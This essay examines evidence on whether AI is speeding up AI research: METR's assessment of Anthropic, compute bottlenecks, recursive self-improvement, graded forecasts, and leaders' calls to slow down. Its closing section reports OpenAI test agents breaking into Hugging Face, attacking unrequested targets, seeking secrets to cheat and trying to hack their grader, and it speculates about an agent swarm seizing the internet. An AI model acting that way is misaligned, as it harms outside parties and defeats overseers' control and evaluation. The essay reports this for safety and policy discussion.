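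METR itself produced the best-known evidence of a gap. In a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant because much of the current evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that a survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

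The argument that the gains do carry over rests largely on how AI companies now use their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic concedes that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the figure would imply for a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model of research output that Kwa tried shows coding agents alone more than doubling it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

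A gain in speed may also be worth less than it seems. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people with a fast assistant start doing tasks that weren't worth the time before. An engineer who builds ten internal dashboards in a day instead of one is ten times faster at building dashboards, but the company may have needed only one.

### Whether computing power or labour limits AI research

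Researchers need chips to test new ideas for training models. If chips are the scarce input, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. People who expect an abrupt acceleration reply that better researchers choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and waste less computing power on bugs.

Economists describe this as a question of substitution, meaning the extent to which more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much faster research goes in three simple cases. In each, labour and compute matter equally at the start, then AI multiplies the amount of research labour while compute for experiments stays fixed.

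| How well labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately well (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| Somewhat badly (elasticity 0.77) | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | About 10 |
| Badly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top two rows are hard to tell apart with existing measurements at ten times the labour, but they describe very different outcomes at a thousand times. Someone who expects a hard limit and someone who expects none can therefore agree on nearly all the evidence so far.

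Historical data haven't settled how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from ten years of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic model implied that labour replaces compute easily. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier growing along with the largest models, the same data implied that labour hardly replaces compute.

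### Whether automated research feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building better AI. The term covers outcomes ranging from a useful boost in AI research to an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement brings the next one sooner until AI is far beyond human ability. Which outcome to expect depends on whether the research gets harder faster than the researchers improve.

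Suppose AI does all the research, better software means proportionately more research labour, and nothing else limits the work. Progress then accelerates if *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far, is above 1. With *r* = 1.5, if the first doubling of quality takes six months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and in the model, quality becomes infinite within about two and a half years. With *r* = 0.7, the next two take 8.1 and 10.9 months, so progress slows even though AI is still improving itself.

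The *r* needed for an explosion depends on how much research relies on compute, which is also disputed. If experiments account for half of research effort, as in the table's top row, and the supply of chips is fixed, the threshold rises from 1 to 2. An *r* of 1.5, which would otherwise be high enough for an explosion, then gives successive doublings of 6, 6.7 and 7.6 months, so progress slows. But companies keep buying more chips, which helps explain why people who doubt an explosion may still expect fast progress.

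The main argument for a high *r* is that AI software has improved very quickly with fairly few researchers. The main argument against is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Some discoveries may also work only in very large models, in which case better software could not replace more hardware. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new paper that models whether such feedback could sustain itself.

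### How fast new technology spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products from it and getting organisations to use them, and think each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Even after a diagnostic system passes an exam, someone has to test it on patients, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise the work around it before a hospital can adopt it. They also argue that AI needs experience of real use to become good at many jobs, so slow adoption would slow improvements in capability too.

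The other side's best evidence is revenue growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. This is very fast if AI is expected to spread as slowly as electricity did. But Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. Total growth therefore sped up partly because Anthropic had become a larger share of the total, which can happen even if neither company's growth accelerates.

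Revenue is also a poor measure of how thoroughly customers have changed the way they work, so the normal-technology view could still be right about most of the economy. The view is weaker when applied to AI research, because an AI company can start using a better research assistant the day it builds one, with no regulator to satisfy and a staff that already knows the system. Much of the argument for timelines of a year or two concerns only those few companies, and outsiders have had very little evidence about what happens inside them.

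### METR at Anthropic

Some forecasters said what would change their minds before anyone had good evidence. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a three-fold acceleration was and how various test results would change their answers. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the two groups' median estimates would be close, at 20.5 and 18 percent. Good scores on day-long research tasks would barely change their estimates, because many already expected such scores by 2027. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times faster. According to its title, learning otherwise would "radically shorten" the author's timelines.

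METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first detailed outside look at the question. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys.

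METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

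When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them could be misleading.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps" 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

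Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. To avoid helping other developers, it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

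METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the project. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests bad faith, but outsiders cannot examine the data themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

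The estimate bears directly on Anthropic's policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. Three sets of informed people can't agree on whether a company has already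 doubled its pace, so a slowdown triggered by such a measure would probably begin with the same disagreement.

### From a doubling to a forecast

Cotra argues that doubling the rate of AI progress is much more dramatic than it sounds. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Software must then improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or two and a half times as fast if software used to contribute two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

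But researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as in the top row of the earlier table, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software progress, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra therefore settles on roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty, as if every researcher did ten days of work in one. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

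The result depends heavily on the share of research effort attributed to labour. For a software speed-up of 2.5 times, Cotra's method gives a labour gain of 6.3 times, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. The gain would be 3.7 times if labour accounted for 70 percent of research effort, and 21 times if it accounted for 30 percent. The agreement with the staff's estimates is somewhat reassuring, but those estimates are self-reports, and the programmers in METR's trial were wrong in similar self-reports.

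The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 within five days. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given only even odds of one before 2029. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (The index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI's 80 percent share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) In August, even the most aggressive of the project's model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. It came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the project's well-known scenario of very fast progress.

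An observation that had less than a 4 percent chance under a model is a good reason to doubt the model, but it can also be a reason to doubt the observation. Suppose someone had given a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times, and that METR would publish an estimate like this one 70 percent of the time if such a speed-up had happened and 10 percent of the time if it hadn't. That person should now give the speed-up a 23 percent chance. If METR would publish such an estimate only 2 percent of the time when there was no such speed-up, the chance rises to 59 percent. People who read the same assessment and started from the same view of AI could reasonably end up that far apart just because they trust METR's methods to different degrees.

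The lower estimate makes a similar difference. If progress has really accelerated 1.4 times, as METR found across all developers, and AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, AI has sped up progress about 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The speedup would then have been little surprise.

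The update also acknowledges that the reason its model was wrong is unknown, and that it was published quickly because the subject was urgent. Requiring the model to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May, as well as 1.7 times in November, made its predictions later, which is a small sign of how much the result depends on one recent measurement.

### Who moved less, and why

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, separated the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will keep accelerating once it has. Many readers had treated the two as one. Davidson thought METR's findings were strong evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for continued acceleration, and divided the feedback loop into three stages to see why.

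Better models appeared to increase research labour much more than Davidson had believed. Two years' worth of progress on the index had produced far more useful labour than expected.

The change was minor for the stage from labour to total research effort, where the dispute is about compute. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless. It does not test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. In the earlier table, the evidence would cast doubt on the bottom row but could not distinguish between the other two. In the first version, posted six days earlier on the forum LessWrong, Davidson wrote that the evidence "rules out" strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. In the later version, Davidson counts it only against the most extreme ones.

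The last stage, from research effort to better models, looked a little stronger because some recent progress came from discoveries that were easier than expected. Davidson argues against sceptics that if AI, hiring and extra compute for experiments did not cause the acceleration, research itself must have become more productive, which also makes an explosion more likely. But Davidson thinks it "could still go either way" and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

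Others changed their forecasts less because they already expected rapid progress. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, made only minor changes and was surprised that so many people were surprised. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such a pace for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. People who had believed the companies therefore had less to learn from METR than people who had dismissed their statements as marketing. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

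Forecasters can also accept the data and draw a different curve. Based on released models alone, Anthropic could have made a single large jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. Such a jump might come from training an unusually large model, and would be little evidence that AI is speeding up research. The unreleased models that METR included make a jump alone hard to defend. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a milder acceleration still fits well, with progress after Mythos 1.63 times as fast as before. This is an informal analysis by one forum user, but it uses the same public data points as everyone else's.

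More data of the same kind may not show which of these curves is right. Models are nearing the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further improvement. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

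### A second company

A general acceleration should show up at other companies too. In its October safety documentation for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's summary, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

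Then Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains.

The two statements are compatible. If discoveries are getting harder, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace. That help would be a major cause of its gains without speeding up its progress. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Staff writing a safety document also have reason to be careful about announcing automated research, while an executive explaining why new models arrive so quickly has reason to emphasize AI's contribution.

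DeepMind's steady trend doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic either. The companies use different models and different indices, and one may be further ahead in automating its research. But no outside team has published an assessment of DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic, and a redacted estimate of acceleration at Anthropic and a reported lack of it at DeepMind are thin evidence for a claim about the whole industry. Forecasters who already expected acceleration will give more weight to Anthropic, and those who didn't can point to DeepMind.

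### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the question in November on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo had spent years warning of an intelligence explosion. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in 2025 and had long stressed that experiments need compute as well as clever researchers. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil at about 20 percent.

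They still disagree, for much the same reasons as before. But Erdil's figure is surprisingly high for a sceptic. In the spring, LEAP's experts gave AGI about the same chance of arriving by 2039, while Erdil gives that chance to a more extreme event happening ten years sooner.

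## Which forecasts of AI progress proved right

Kokotajlo and Erdil can't settle their argument until 2029, but many older forecasts can already be checked. In October 2026 Todd, who had been a forecaster in LEAP, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and concluded that AI had improved faster than almost everyone expected. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders expected slightly too much. The original surveys mostly support this ranking, although some of the errors were smaller than his review suggests and a few groups of forecasters did well.

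### Benchmarks and revenue

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to score 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts expected a score of 90 percent or more, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. AI had scored 94 percent by September 2026.

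The question's background text may have encouraged low forecasts. It quoted a small model's results from March 2025, which average about 9 percent, although a larger model had already scored 24 percent. But people betting money much later also forecast poorly. In May 2026, traders in the prediction market *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027* gave that outcome only a 20 to 23 percent chance.

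Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 they expected a top score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. However, a reader pointed out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14 percent would mean solving about two and 53 percent would mean solving eight, so the forecast for 2026 was too low by three to six problems.

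The evidence on the time horizon is less clear. Todd writes that most LEAP panellists expected AI to reach 3 hours, at 80 percent success, by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, however, 3 hours was only the public's median forecast. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, both slightly more than the 3.1 hours METR measured in May. With more than seven months of the year left, both forecasts were still very likely to be too low. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would pass Todd's own forecast of 6 hours in December.

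Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies by the end of the year may be too high.

### A group that was about right

A different survey complicates the claim that almost everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

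| Measure | Value at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon raised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software issues | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
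| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Some of that error came from the survey's outdated baseline, which used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. But tripling that in a year, the fastest growth many respondents had in mind, would still give only $19.2 billion.

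They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its models' biological and chemical risk rating to "high" during 2025, which it did. But they overestimated, by more than a factor of three, how many Americans would make technology their main concern. People who thought AI was about to become dangerous therefore expected the public to react sooner than it did, even though they underestimated how soon one of the dangers would arrive.

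Some forecasts overestimated progress even on benchmarks. The 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) gave a median forecast of 65.7 percent, but the actual best score was 40.7 percent.

### Mathematics

Forecasters did worst on unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic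 proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

LEAP's experts were closer. In late summer 2025 they gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd gave 7 percent for 2027 and describes that forecast as "woefully off". The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, but under stricter conditions that required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

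The forecasts for 2027 are low partly because of how LEAP's question is resolved. It depends on reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize. Many of the forecasters who gave low numbers said this rule made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do, and the question for 2027 may officially resolve as "no". The rule does less to explain the 2030 forecast, because a solution found in 2026 leaves time for the prize.

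Other forecasters who gave low estimates did so for reasons that have since proved wrong. They wrote that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs, and that AI built on language models could not produce them without an entirely new architecture. In June 2025 the Clay institute's president said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to work on the problems. A few people did expect the progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a prediction that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called "pure fantasy".

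### The 2022 tournament

The longest formal record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI later did.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
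| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are better read as one large surprise than as four separate ones, because language models improved faster than expected in general, which made all four more likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but those figures assume that the outcomes were independent.

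Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI could therefore come from knowing the field or simply from expecting more of their own technology.

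Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either. The rule did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, so its success doesn't show that extrapolation is the best way to predict AGI.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

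Most forecasters correctly expected that using AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Building AI has already affected GDP. The economist Jason Furman attributed roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. In LEAP, the median expert expected the number of jobs in a group of white-collar occupations to grow by 2 percent over six years, compared with 6.8 percent if the earlier trend continued. That forecast can't be checked until the end of 2030.

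Todd thinks company leaders' forecasts were only a little early, and that readers who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. One example is the forecast about the Navier–Stokes problem. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI, a rival, solved it 20 months later.

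AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favourable to prominent forecasters. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September, it counts four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025
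- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Amodei's prediction now looks early rather than foolish, given how much code AI writes at the leading companies. Musk's prediction of imminent AGI failed outright. Several company leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Todd's verdict that such leaders were only slightly early can't yet be applied to these predictions, which matter most for a slowdown.

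The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred, though by a smaller margin than its critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the stated pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 percent.

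Accuracy varied widely around this average. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5 percent. It had OpenAI reaching a $500 billion valuation four months earlier than it did. But it underestimated revenue, with its leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. The result for the time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is graded. Progress ran at 66 percent of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace the model should have shown.

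### Two errors of method

In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and attributes the low forecasts partly to this mistake, which is easy to repeat.

Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks. Two years later, its time horizon would be about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months (the old trend) or 64 hours if it doubled every four months (the new trend). A forecaster who compromises on 5.5 months predicts 21 hours, which is a third of the true figure if the new trend holds and about twice the true figure if the old one returns. The compromise limits the worst error, so it is reasonable for someone who has to give a single number. But giving both figures with a probability for each would be more informative, since neither trend leads to 21 hours. As it turned out,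 the faster trend continued.

The second mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. If AI makes steady progress on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent. If a score has risen from 2 to 4 percent in six months, adding 2 points every six months gives 12 percent after another two years, while doubling the score every six months gives 64 percent. Six months after that, doubling gives an impossible 128 percent. Forecasters can avoid scores above 100 percent by multiplying the odds of solving a problem instead of the score, which gives 42 percent after two years and 60 percent six months later.

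For FrontierMath, the choice of starting point affects the forecast more than the choice of scale. The record was 2 percent when the 2025 survey opened and 40.7 percent at the end of that year. Continuing that change for nine more months gives about 70 percent on a linear scale and 90 percent on the odds scale, and the actual score was 94 percent. But OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score to 24 percent at about the time of the survey, and from there the two methods give 53 and 55 percent. Rapid gains can also end early, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, where some forecasters overshot because they expected scores to rise quickly to the benchmark's ceiling.

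### From a short record to a long forecast

The available tests don't show that people who were right about 2025 and 2026 will also be right about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference could be due to chance.

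People can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of how close AGI is. Accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

The choice of questions also affects the record. Forecasters often use benchmarks because the results are clear within a year or two, but companies also train their models to do well on them. If LEAP's AGI forecast is corrected for past errors, the new date depends on which errors are used. AI reached the FrontierMath score that experts expected by the end of 2030 in less than a quarter of the time they had predicted. Dividing the 24 years between 2026 and their median AGI date of 2050 by four gives about 2032. The experts have been about right on employment so far, so a correction based on those forecasts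 would leave the date at 2050. The FrontierMath correction also counts some evidence twice, because the experts gave their 2050 date in the spring of 2026, after much of the surprising progress had happened.

Some of the people who graded these forecasts had a stake in the results. Todd was a member of the panel he graded, and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and the AI Futures Project also helped to write Epoch AI's analysis. Lifland and Kokotajlo have published results that count against them, and when different ways of averaging put progress at between 58 and 84 percent of *AI 2027*'s pace, they chose a figure near the bottom of that range. Their judgement that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions are on pace is harder to check, because they had to decide what counted as a match.

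Surveys of experts don't fit well with the complaint that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. The complaint may be fair to some individuals, and some recent survey dates do fall in that range. The 2023 AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task and LEAP's date for AGI were each about 24 years ahead. But if this were only a habit, the date should get later by about a year every year, and the AI Impacts date had instead moved 13 years earlier since 2022. The same survey's date for occupations, rather than tasks, was 93 years ahead.

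The reasons people give may be more useful than their scores. A forecaster who expected AGI to be distant because language models could not do original mathematics was wrong about that and should now expect it sooner. A forecaster whose reason was that hospitals and law firms change slowly does not need to revise it, since the forecasts about the wider economy have held up so far. The tournament's next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

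## What the people building AI say about slowing down

According to Todd's review, company leaders predicted recent AI progress better than most people, though they slightly overestimated it. In September 2026, several of them said AI was now advancing too fast.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July, asked the US government for tools to slow AI and said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 11 September Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that humanity "may not survive this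 transition".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. He was worried then that politics was too slow for AI, and by September he also wanted AI to slow down.

### Amodei's two reasons

One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. METR's assessment at Anthropic, published eight weeks later, broadly supported this.

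The other was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information it could use to cheat on the test, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Amodei emphasises how the agents worked together. He says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

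Some people called this AI going rogue, but some researchers thought that phrase made the agents sound too human, since the agents were working towards a goal that people had set. Amodei's argument doesn't depend on who is right. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm, equally prone to ignoring its instructions, could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

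That forecast assumes that capabilities will improve but safeguards will not improve much. Amodei supports it by noting that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so better management at OpenAI alone would not solve the problem. The date is less certain than the direction, because his prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code came true later than he said, and this one may too.

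### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposes to start by placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Amodei calls placing these evaluators the key step for verification, because rivals can't see for themselves whether a company that promises to slow down is doing so. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

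Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei writes that the steps do not have to happen strictly in this order.

Amodei expects the extra time to be useful because current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can observe these behaviours and test remedies. Trying to solve the alignment problems of 2023's models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if spent on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue what its developers intend.

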